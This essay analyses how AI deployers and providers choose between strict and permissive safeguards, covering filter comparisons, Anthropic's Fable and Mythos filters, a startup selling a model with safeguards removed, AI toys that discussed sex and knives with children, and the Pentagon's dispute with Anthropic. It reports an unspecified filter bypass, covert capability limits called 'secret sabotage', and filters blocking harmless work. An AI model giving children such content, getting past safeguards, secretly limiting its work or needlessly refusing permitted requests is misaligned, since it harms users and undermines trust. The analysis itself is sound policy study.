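Judges then compared the two responses to each statement and decided which, if either, was more moderated, for example because it refused, added warnings or avoided the question. Two of the researchers judged the pairs together, and two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged them separately. The table gives the number of statements, out of 100, for which each judge found one interface stricter. The judge saw no difference in the rest.

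| Judge | Gemini: website stricter | Gemini: API stricter | ChatGPT: website stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

All three judges found the website stricter more often than the API, but the evidence doesn't firmly support Lipphardt and colleagues' conclusion that the difference is systematic. The human judges found a net difference of only two statements in a hundred for each model. If neither interface were stricter, a split as uneven as GPT-4o's 18 to 9 would occur by chance about one time in eight, and one as uneven as 18 to 13 nearly half the time. Only Claude's gaps are too large to be chance, but Claude agreed with the human judges on just 14% of the ChatGPT pairs.

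The researchers also used a classifier to label each response separately as moderated or not. As expected, it labelled more of ChatGPT's responses as moderated on the website (86%) than through the API (26%). Gemini's results went the other way, with 78% labelled as moderated on the website and 89% through the API.

A more basic problem is that a filter only passes or blocks a text, and much of what the judges counted as moderation is neither. Asked about depictions of the prophet, Gemini's website added prominent warnings about religious sensitivities, while the API gave a detailed history. Such warnings come from how the model answers, which depends on its training and on any hidden instructions the website adds. The two interfaces also differ in response length. Gemini's API responses were 34% longer than those on its website, while ChatGPT's website responses were about twice as long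 as those from its API.

The study also had no set of harmless statements for comparison. If the websites add more caveats to every answer, including answers about gardening, the difference has little to do with safety. Lipphardt and colleagues acknowledge this gap and that they can't tell from outside whether the differences are deliberate. At most, the study weakly supports the idea that providers are more careful in their own consumer products. It isn't evidence about what independent deployers choose, because the researchers used settings the providers had chosen.

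### Two versions of Claude on OpenRouter

OpenRouter, which passes requests from apps to models from many providers, offered deployers a more direct choice. For a time, it sold the same Claude models in two versions. OpenRouter moderated the standard version itself and left moderation of the other, which it called self-moderated, to Anthropic. According to OpenRouter's *Self-Moderated Variant*, a deployer could switch by adding ":beta" to the model's name, so switching took almost no effort.

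Each version's share of the traffic would help test the prediction. OpenRouter publishes rankings of models by the number of tokens (small pieces of text) they process. It counts variants of the same model separately and leaves out requests that users or apps keep private. If it counted this way when both versions of Claude were on sale, its records would contain the split.

But even a large majority for the self-moderated version would be hard to interpret. On its page for Claude 2.0, OpenRouter described the self-moderated version as "a faster endpoint" that was otherwise identical for any request that passed moderation. It was probably faster because requests didn't have to wait for OpenRouter's check. Deployers care a lot about delay, so many would have switched even if both versions had blocked the same requests.

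It isn't clear whether the self-moderated version was more permissive. Anthropic still moderated the responses, and OpenRouter gave no error rates for either version. OpenRouter suggested that self-moderation could be "more nuanced and context-aware", which might mean fewer false blocks, fewer misses or both.

Records of individual apps could help show whether developers switched for speed or for looser moderation. A recipe app would have gained speed from switching but almost nothing from looser moderation, because few of its requests come close to being blocked. An app for writing horror stories could have gained both. If the two kinds of app switched at the same rate, speed would be enough to explain it. If the horror apps switched much more often, moderation probably mattered, but it would still be unclear whether their developers wanted to avoid false blocks or get harmful answers.

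### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic offers two versions of one model without the differences in speed and quality that make OpenRouter's case hard to interpret, but most customers have little choice between them. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, are the same underlying model at the same price. Fable 5 was open to everyone and had strict filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. Mythos 5 had the cybersecurity filters lifted and was available only to approved partners, mainly organisations that defend important software and infrastructure.

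Anthropic decided who could use Mythos. If any deployer could have picked either version, the share who picked Mythos would have measured demand for a looser filter almost perfectly.

The looser version also keeps some filters. Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry filters for selected biology researchers but keep the cybersecurity filters. Each group would get a permissive filter only in the area where its legitimate work looks most like misuse.

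When one of Fable 5's filters detects a risky request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and Anthropic tells the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. It makes a strict filter cheaper for the deployer, because a user who triggers a false block still gets an answer. In the earlier worked example, a false block cost five cents. If the weaker model's answer cuts that to one cent and causes no harm, the break-even share falls from 17% to about 3%, and many more deployers would be content with the strict filter.

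Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", meaning probably harmless requests that the filters block so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release.

Over the following three months, the filters became stricter and then looser, and no deployer changed a setting in either case. The stricter phase began on 12 June, three days after the launch, when the US government imposed export controls on both models. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so it suspended both models for everyone. It trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The new filter also blocked more harmless requests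 during routine coding.

This episode helps explain why Anthropic doesn't let deployers set these filters. Anthropic lost more than two weeks of sales of its best models because of a bypass that, by its own account, exposed only routine defensive work. A deployer who had loosened the filter would have borne only a small part of that loss.

Customers pushed for less restrictive filters. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that sent about 85% fewer biology questions to the weaker model. Users had been triggering the filter with questions about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork. The company released Fable 5.1 at the start of September, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Joseph Perla, founder of a company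 that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users had wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

This looks a little like catering, since deployers complained, some looked for alternatives, and Anthropic made its filters less intrusive for everyone. But Anthropic had said at launch that the filters were stricter than ideal and that it would narrow them as soon as it could, so it may have been following an existing plan.

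To tell whether the change improved the filter or only loosened it to please customers, one would need to know how much harm the filter missed before and after. Suppose the original filter caught 10,000 biology requests, of which 100 were dangerous. A cut of 85% leaves 1,500, which could include anywhere from all 100 dangerous requests, making the filter more accurate, to none of them, making it useless. The original filter caught most questions about biology and chemistry, so a large part of the cut was very likely harmless questions, but the 85% figure can't rule out that the filter also stopped catching some dangerous ones.

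Customers can press a provider to change its limits, or look for a better filter elsewhere, only if they know the limits exist. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic had secretly restricted the model's use for AI research. The company backed down the day after the launch, when researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage".

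Anthropic has since opened the looser versions to more customers. According to its *Cyber Verification Program*, approved security professionals have been able to get one of three levels of access since October 2026, on any paid plan or through a linked cloud account. Everyone else can still use the standard models to review code or fix known flaws, but Anthropic warns that its filters may interrupt work such as analysing malware. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos. Fable and Mythos still have the same underlying model and the same price.

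The number of applicants would measure demand for looser filters, but mostly among people with a good reason to want them. For a company that analyses malware, almost every false block interrupts paid work. Even thousands of applications from such companies would be little evidence of whether a shop or a homework app would switch the filters off if it could do so without applying.

### A company that sells models with fewer refusals

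Deployers who can't or don't want to get approval can go elsewhere. Abliteration, a Palo Alto startup founded in 2025, advertises AI that "doesn't say no". Wright (2026) reported in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that the company released a new model at the end of August 2026. The model is a version of GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with many of the usual safeguards removed.

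Abliteration promotes the model for offensive cybersecurity, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and testing AI agents. Legitimate customers doing this work need the model to do things that would be harmful if done for malicious users. Wright thinks the company is aiming at developers who find mainstream safeguards, especially Anthropic's, too sensitive, and notes that many Fable 5 customers complained in June about refusals of harmless requests.

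Choosing such a model reduces safety more than turning off a filter does. The model in Karne's test would have answered about eleven times as many harmful requests if it had never refused. A deployer could still put a filter in front of an Abliteration model, but the filter would have to catch all the requests that the model's own refusals used to stop.

A spokesperson told Wright that the company's models won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. So even a supplier whose appeal is its permissiveness doesn't offer the most permissive product it could make, perhaps because some content would bring legal trouble or drive away the security firms it wants as customers.

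The evidence of demand is thin. Wright names no customers and gives no sales figures, and a young company can launch products for years on investors' money. The investor and podcast host Ejaaz Amahadeen warned that the model would create a "grey market" in similar products, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations was alarmed that US companies could sell such capabilities without any regulation. Neither offered evidence of how many people are buying the model.

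The complaints about Fable 5 are better evidence that deployers dislike false blocks than that they want a model that never refuses. Anthropic released Fable 5.1, with fewer interventions, the day after Abliteration launched its model. If developers are leaving the large providers because of false blocks, Abliteration should find it harder to win customers as those providers' filters improve. If it keeps growing anyway, its customers probably want something that a more accurate filter would still block.

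## AI toys built on general-purpose models

Unlike a security firm, a toy maker has hardly any reason to want a model that rarely refuses, since parents don't want a teddy bear that talks about sex. Yet several AI toys on sale in 2025 and 2026 did talk about sex. These toys send a child's words over the internet to a general-purpose model, such as one of OpenAI's, and read the answer aloud. As the deployer, the toy maker has to make a model meant for adults suitable for children as young as three.

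The best-documented case is Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. The education fund of the US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer group, tested the bear in 2025 and has followed it since.

### How Kumma compared with other toys

*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross et al., 2025) describes PIRG's tests of four AI toys, one of which couldn't hold an internet connection. The researchers asked the other three where to find dangerous household objects, and raised sex, drugs and violence. They did this in both short exchanges and conversations of ten minutes to an hour, because a model's safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on. They set the user's age to 5 on the two toys that had an age setting, which the third toy, Kumma, lacked.

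| | Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio | Miko 3, a small robot | Kumma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $99 | $199 | $99 |
| Advertised ages | 3–12 | 5–10 | None given |
| Dangerous objects it helped to find | Plastic bags | Plastic bags, matches | Knives, pills, matches, plastic bags |
| Sex, drugs and violence, short exchanges | Usually changed the subject | Usually referred the child to an adult | Gave some information, then changed the subject |
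| The same topics, long conversations | Kept to its limits | Kept no memory beyond a few prompts | Discussed sex explicitly |

Customers could choose Kumma's model on a web page. The default was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the bear was running when it told the researchers where to find knives. In long conversations on the same model, the bear explained sexual practices in detail and brought up some that the researchers hadn't mentioned. On a model from Mistral, it gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match and warned that matches are for grown-ups.

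PIRG didn't report asking both models the same questions, so its results can't show which was more permissive. They suggest that Kumma had weak protection whichever model it ran. A filter designed for children and placed between the model and the toy's speaker could have screened both models' replies.

The researchers were adults who sometimes pressed the toys hard, and they admit that a child is unlikely to ask about "kink". They also give examples instead of failure rates because the toys' answers varied from one attempt to the next. Still, Curio's rocket did much better than Kumma under similar questioning. The two toys cost the same, and the rocket probably used OpenAI's models too, since Curio lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data. The difference between the toys therefore probably came from what their makers added to the model. Curio promised in its app that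 its toys avoid adult themes, while FoloToy made no claim on its website to have robust safeguards.

### The suspension and the return to sale

PIRG published its report on 13 November 2025, and OpenAI suspended FoloToy the next day for violating its policies. FoloToy at first withdrew only Kumma. Futurism then reported that the company had halted sales of all its products and promised a safety audit of the whole range.

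Sales resumed on 24 November, eleven days after the report. In its announcement, FoloToy described a "deep, company-wide internal safety audit", stronger content moderation and new safety rules in its cloud system. It did not name the model or the filter that the bear would now use.

Reports differ on which model powered FoloToy's teddy bear, Kumma. Gizmodo found FoloToy's website advertising GPT-4o, the model OpenAI had supposedly cut off. Futurism found two versions of the newer GPT-5.1 on the page where customers choose a model. According to eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*, the website said that Kumma ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

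Landymore reports in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that FoloToy was still offering GPT-5.1 when PIRG looked again in early 2026, although OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked. FoloToy may have made a false claim, opened a new account under another name, or reached OpenAI's models through another company's platform. Public evidence doesn't establish which model the bear used after its return, and there is even less evidence about its filter.

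PIRG tested FoloToy's Kumma bear again in December 2025 and found that it no longer explained kinks or how to light matches, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reported that when PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats. The improvement could have come from a new model, a new filter or better instructions to the model. FoloToy made the change within a month, so technical difficulty probably wasn't what had kept it from doing so earlier.

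### What providers ask a toy maker

In March 2026 PIRG published a second investigation, *Not for Kids. Found in Toys*, on how toy makers get access to these models. *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, NBC News Clone's rewritten copy of an NBC News report, reports that PIRG found more than 20 toys whose sellers claimed to use OpenAI's systems and five whose sellers claimed to use Google's. The true numbers could be lower, because some sellers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products or claimed to use both companies' systems, or higher, because toy makers don't have to advertise which model they use.

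PIRG's researchers also signed up as developers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the researchers planned to build and whether it was for minors. Da Costa reports in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* that PIRG had registered as "PIRG AI Toy Inc." That name strongly suggested the product was for children.

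| Provider | Minimum age for its own chatbot | Did it ask about products for children? | Rule for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 | No | May build for children but must keep minors safe |
| Google | 13 | No | May not build services aimed at under-18s or likely to attract them |
| xAI | 13 | No | Business terms lack the age limit in the consumer terms |
| Anthropic | 18 | Yes | Must add age-appropriate safeguards and tell users that the product uses AI |

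The researchers then built a chatbot imitating an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms (OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's), each in less than 15 minutes, which shows how quickly a toy maker can get started. The bears might still have passed a safety test, and Anthropic may have considered the answers to its questions, since it allows products for minors if they have safeguards.

A provider can reasonably bar young children from its own chatbot but let developers use the same model in children's products, because a developer could build something much narrower, such as a reading tutor with a strict filter. This works only if somebody checks that the developer has added the safeguards. WISPIRG's *AI chatbots aren't for kids...so why are they in toys?* (2026), an email from PIRG's Wisconsin branch, says that providers do "almost no vetting" of these developers.

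OpenAI told PIRG that its rules protecting minors apply to every developer, that it acts against those who break them, and that it runs classifiers to detect harmful use. In 2025, it had also told PIRG that it gives developers tools for detecting harmful content, though PIRG couldn't establish whether toy makers had to use them. Anthropic pointed to its requirement for age-appropriate safeguards, and Google and xAI didn't reply to NBC News. OpenAI suspended FoloToy only after PIRG had published transcripts of the bear's conversations, though OpenAI's monitoring may well catch some developers.

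### Arbitrage, permissiveness or neglect

This is mostly not regulatory arbitrage, because toy makers generally didn't need to arrange their business to escape stricter rules. A company that wants to put one of these models in a toy normally has to become a developer, whatever it thinks of the age limits, and OpenAI's developer rules allow products for children. Google's rules don't, so a toy maker that really uses Gemini is breaking them.

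The sign-up forms leave some room for arbitrage, though nobody has shown that a toy maker exploited it. NBC News found that Anthropic's extra guidelines on products for minors never appeared if a developer registered as an individual instead of an organisation. FoloToy's apparent move to Coze after OpenAI suspended it looks more suspicious, but the company probably wasn't looking for a more lenient supplier, since its bear became stricter afterwards. The episode is better evidence that a provider's ban is weak when the customer can easily get a model elsewhere.

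FoloToy may have had a commercial reason to want a permissive bear. Mattel's Hello Barbie, a talking doll released in 2015, chose its replies from thousands of scripted lines. Newer toys appeal because they can talk about almost anything, and a toy that keeps changing the subject is less fun. Murray and colleagues note that Miko 3's short memory may make it less engaging but also limits how far a conversation can stray. FoloToy was also introducing a $4.90 monthly subscription, which gave it another reason to keep children talking.

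I find this less convincing than neglect, though.

 

Nothing in PIRG's account suggests that FoloToy compared filters and picked the loosest, or that it loosened one it already had. FoloToy's default model was a mainstream one with its own safety training, even though uncensored models were easy to find. Sexually explicit talk was also no use to a company selling to families, and FoloToy removed it soon after the report.

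Adding a filter would have taken some work, even though OpenAI offers one for free. That filter caught about three-quarters of harmful requests in the test by Waibl and colleagues, so it would probably have stopped some of the sexual talk. It would have helped much less with the question about knives, because telling an adult that knives are in the kitchen drawer is harmless. A toy maker needs a filter that covers what is harmful to children, and has to test it in long conversations.

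Toy makers that add safeguards can still do it badly. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) covers three toys, including Miko 3. All three had safeguards, but 27% of their responses were unsuitable for children.

A company might skip the work for financial reasons, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a good children's filter costs $20,000 to build and test, and a scandal would cost the toy maker $100,000 in lost sales. The filter pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of a scandal by more than 20 percentage points. PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, while campaigners found more than 50 on Amazon's US site alone, so the chance of PIRG picking any particular toy was probably below 14%. On these numbers, a toy maker would go without the filter even if false blocks cost it nothing.

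Neglect and a preference for permissiveness can both lead to a toy with weak filters, but they call for different remedies. If the problem is neglect, a provider could fix much of it by offering a free children's filter and turning it on by default for every developer who declares a toy. A toy maker that wanted looser conversations would turn it off. No provider has published results from a trial of this default, and some do the opposite. Google, for example, leaves Gemini's adjustable filters off by default.

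### Publicity, retailers and new laws

FoloToy's failure had little effect on the company until it was publicized. The company then temporarily stopped selling all its products and, at least officially, lost its main model supplier. Bigger brands have more to lose and may be more careful from the start. Mattel, which announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2025, wasn't aiming the resulting products at children under 13, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025).

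Publicity worked less well on Alilo, which sells a talking plastic bunny for children as young as three. After PIRG criticised the bunny in December 2025, Alilo said it was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed review". A year later the bunny still gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find bleach and knives. PIRG concluded that "whatever fix Alilo put in place has proven insufficient". The bunny's safeguards became less reliable as conversations went on, which suggests that Alilo did have a filter or something like it.

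Other companies seem to have learned little from FoloToy's trouble. A $120 panda from GoLabs gave PIRG's researchers a ten-point list of places to look for knives. A Contixo plush cat, advertised for "safe roleplay" from age three, described massacres and gang rape when NBC News tested it. Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove the cat from their online stores (Tangermann, 2026, *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*).

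On 23 November 2026, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys for children. According to *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026), Amazon was removing most of them by 2 December, but eBay had not done the same. Amazon now requires brands to get approval in advance and meet extra safety and privacy conditions, but the campaigners say it hasn't made clear how approval will work.

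Giella (2026) reported in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* that the brands Amazon removed include Curio, Miko, Alilo, GoLabs and Contixo. Curio and Miko had done fairly well in PIRG's first test of inappropriate content, though PIRG objected to other things, such as a Curio toy that listened whenever it was on. If a retailer removes strict and permissive toys alike, a strict filter gives its maker no sales advantage there. Approval in advance could restore that advantage, provided Amazon tests the filters and lets the better toys back in.

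Lawmakers have mostly proposed restricting the toys themselves instead of setting a standard for their filters. In October 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal announced a bill that would ban companion chatbots for minors. Public Citizen's *AI is not a Toy* offers states a model bill that prohibits all AI toys. In March 2026, Senators Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand instead urged the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to act against deceptive marketing, objecting that sellers claim educational benefits without evidence (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

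California has gone furthest in restricting AI toys. *When a toy becomes a friend* (Belsky, 2026) reports that a new state law will pause sales of AI chatbot toys to children under 16. The pause starts on 1 January 2027, according to *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (toynews-online.biz, 2026). It removes the temptation to sell children's toys with weak filters, but it also blocks sales of those with strong filters.

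The age limit may give sellers a new loophole. The groups that wrote to Amazon found many listings that promoted toys for children as young as three but gave an age range of 16 to 18. Some of these may have been mistakes. But if California's regulators go by the stated age, a seller could keep selling the same toy with the same filter by changing the age on the listing.

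## The Pentagon's demand for models without the supplier's restrictions

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, is a big enough customer to demand changes to a provider's rules, which a toy maker largely has to accept. In 2026 it told its AI suppliers to allow every lawful use of their models, and it blacklisted Anthropic for insisting on two exceptions. Few deployers have so openly chosen suppliers based on how little those suppliers restrict use, although the disputed restrictions were mostly contract terms, not filters.

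### From contract to blacklist

The military began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon included Anthropic in a $200 million AI contract, according to Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion, excerpted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

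Anthropic had relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude could pick a target and launch a strike without a human decision. In a complaint quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic says the Pentagon had previously agreed to both prohibitions.

In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the Department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Hegseth announced that he would exclude Anthropic from the Department's supply chain, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a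 "supply chain risk" on 3 March. Three days later, the Department's chief information officer set a 180-day limit for removing Claude.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

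### Contract terms, training and filters

Hegseth demanded a change to the contract, though news reports often say that Anthropic refused to remove its "guardrails", which sounds like a filter. A filter blocks a request whether or not the contract allows it, while a contract term only forbids a use. If the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance anyway, Anthropic would have had to find out and then object, sue or stop supplying the model.

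The dispute also involved technical limits from Claude's training. In the D.C. Circuit's September ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into the model, for example against making biological or nuclear weapons, and that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Even if Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses," Claude would therefore have kept refusing some of the Pentagon's requests until Anthropic retrained it.

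OpenAI's agreement also combines a broad permission with technical limits. The table compares the position in Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) with the OpenAI terms reported by TechInformed.

| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful uses except two | All lawful purposes |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of US persons (wording added on 2 March) |
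| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | The model may not direct weapons by itself where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control |
| Technical safeguards | Restrictions trained into the model | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud and keeps control of its filters |

The two companies differ most on weapons. Anthropic's limit is fixed, while OpenAI's depends partly on Department policy, which the Department can rewrite. They ended up with fairly similar limits on surveillance, though OpenAI's wording could allow surveillance that the Department calls unintentional.

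OpenAI also said it could update its filters to check that the Pentagon was following the contract. A customer that only wanted the fewest technical restrictions should have objected to that. The Pentagon may have cared more about who has the final say over what the military does than about technical restrictions.

In June, Trump issued a memo that requires suppliers to get the government's approval before they disable, degrade or modify a model that troops depend on, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. If the memo covers filters, OpenAI would need approval to make its own stricter.

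The terms Google and xAI accepted are less clear. Hegseth's January order covered AI contracts in general, so both companies probably had to allow all lawful uses as well. But OpenAI's agreement shows that a supplier can attach quite a few conditions to that phrase.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon argues that elected officials decide what the military may lawfully do, and that a company selling it software shouldn't add limits of its own. Hegseth called Anthropic's terms an unacceptable "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". On this view, accepting the two exceptions would let a private firm set policy that voters can't change.

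The Department also denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. Spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the Department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported.

The second part of the case is that a commander who relies on a model needs to know it will work in the middle of an operation. Katsas took this worry seriously, writing of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Government lawyers argued that the Department can't inspect a model as it would a piece of hardware, because models are too large and opaque. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, similarly argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier on which missions depend creates uncertainty if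 it keeps control over lawful military uses.

The need for predictability is a stronger reason to reject hidden or changeable technical restrictions than to reject two exceptions written into a contract, which the Pentagon could read in advance. But written exceptions can also be unclear in practice. According to Katsas, a dispute arose over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation that was already under way.

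### Anthropic's case

Anthropic said it supported every lawful national security use except autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. It argued that AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. The first objection is partly about the product, since a manufacturer that thinks its model will misidentify targets has a reason to keep it out of autonomous weapons even if the law permits that use.

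The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from someone else. Instead, as Notice & Comment describes, it invoked a rarely used security law and sought to halt the use of Claude immediately. Anthropic also objected to this penalty, calling it retaliation for its public views on AI safety.

The two sides probably disagreed about who would decide borderline cases, such as whether analysing purchased location data counts as mass surveillance or how much human involvement makes a weapon no longer autonomous. That would explain why the Pentagon wouldn't accept the exceptions even if it wanted neither use, and why Anthropic insisted on banning surveillance that was already illegal.

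### Two rulings on two designations

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, and the courts reached opposite results. According to Anthropic's (2026) appeal brief, the Washington case concerned 41 U.S.C. § 4713 and the California case concerned 10 U.S.C. § 3252.

| | District court, San Francisco, 27 August | Appeals court, Washington, 25 September |
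|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found no reason to think that Anthropic would sabotage its model (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). She also noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which would be unusual if it suspected sabotage. Lin objected to the Pentagon punishing Anthropic, but not to it choosing another supplier. Weinger (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, quotes her as saying that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

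In Washington, Katsas concluded from the order of events that the Department acted because Anthropic turned down the "all lawful uses" term. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, but the Department had kept buying from it and acted only when Anthropic refused that term.

The appeals judges also disagreed about what counts as a supply chain risk. The law describes a risk that someone may sabotage a product or otherwise manipulate it to disrupt its use. The majority thought this could include a supplier whose restrictions might stop the product from working as the military needs. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had hostile states in mind, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

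The two results are compatible because they concern different measures. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. But Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The courts' explanations of the Pentagon's motive are much harder to reconcile.

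On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, arguing that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

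### Choosing suppliers by their restrictions

The ruling against Anthropic is the better evidence that deployers reward permissiveness. If Katsas is right about the Pentagon's motive, a large customer dropped a supplier because a rival would accept fewer limits. If Lin is right that the Pentagon was mainly punishing a critic, the case is weaker evidence of what customers want from a model.

The Pentagon has unusual reasons to dislike restrictions. Many of the people harmed by its mistakes would be outsiders, and a refusal in the middle of an operation could get people killed. In the earlier worked example, a false block cost five cents. If it cost a little over 30 cents, the permissive filter would be the better choice even for a deployer who paid for all the harm. But missed harm would also do far more damage in war, so the example can't show whether the Pentagon was right.

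Replacing Claude was also slow. The 180 days ran out at the start of September, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the move was still unfinished. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said that month that about 90% of the classified work had left Anthropic. The Department had required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use the company as a subcontractor. Amodei offered to supply the models at nominal cost during the transition. A deployer who dislikes a filter can often replace it far more easily, and needs much less determination than the Pentagon showed.

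Ordinary deployers also lack the Pentagon's means of punishing a supplier. A private customer in the Pentagon's place could have withdrawn, at most, the $200 million contract. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Its lawsuit gives it a reason to overstate the loss, but even $1 billion would be five times the contract's value. A supplier deciding whether to give in to the Pentagon therefore has to consider possible losses far larger than the contract.

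### Whether rivals loosened their terms

OpenAI, a competitor, quickly offered looser terms by accepting the broad wording that Anthropic had refused. But OpenAI kept its filters, so the case only partly fits the economic prediction that suppliers competing for military customers would loosen or remove their filters. OpenAI also made this concession to only one customer.

Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* presents the agreement as part of a wider retreat on safety. Its other main example is Anthropic itself, which around the same time revised its policy so that it no longer promises to delay a potentially catastrophic model if it believes it has lost a significant lead over its rivals. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that all the labs "succumb to the incentives".

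The revised policy is good evidence that competition affects how cautious a laboratory will be, because its condition explicitly mentions Anthropic's lead. It is weaker evidence about filters, because it covers when to develop or release a model, not what the model may do for customers. Anthropic made the change while refusing to give way on surveillance and weapons, so a company can loosen one safeguard under pressure and keep another.

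Laboratories also faced some pressure to keep their restrictions. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, even though their employers were competing for Anthropic's business. Researchers are scarce, so laboratories that need them have a reason to care what they think of military contracts.

### What Anthropic gained and lost

Anthropic's refusal seems to have won it some consumers. Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store download charts in the days after the dispute became public. Downloads don't necessarily bring in revenue, and publicity alone may explain some of them. Still, this is a rare sign that the public can reward a supplier for being strict when the restriction is easy to understand and widely reported, though hardly anyone would notice a change in a filter's threshold.

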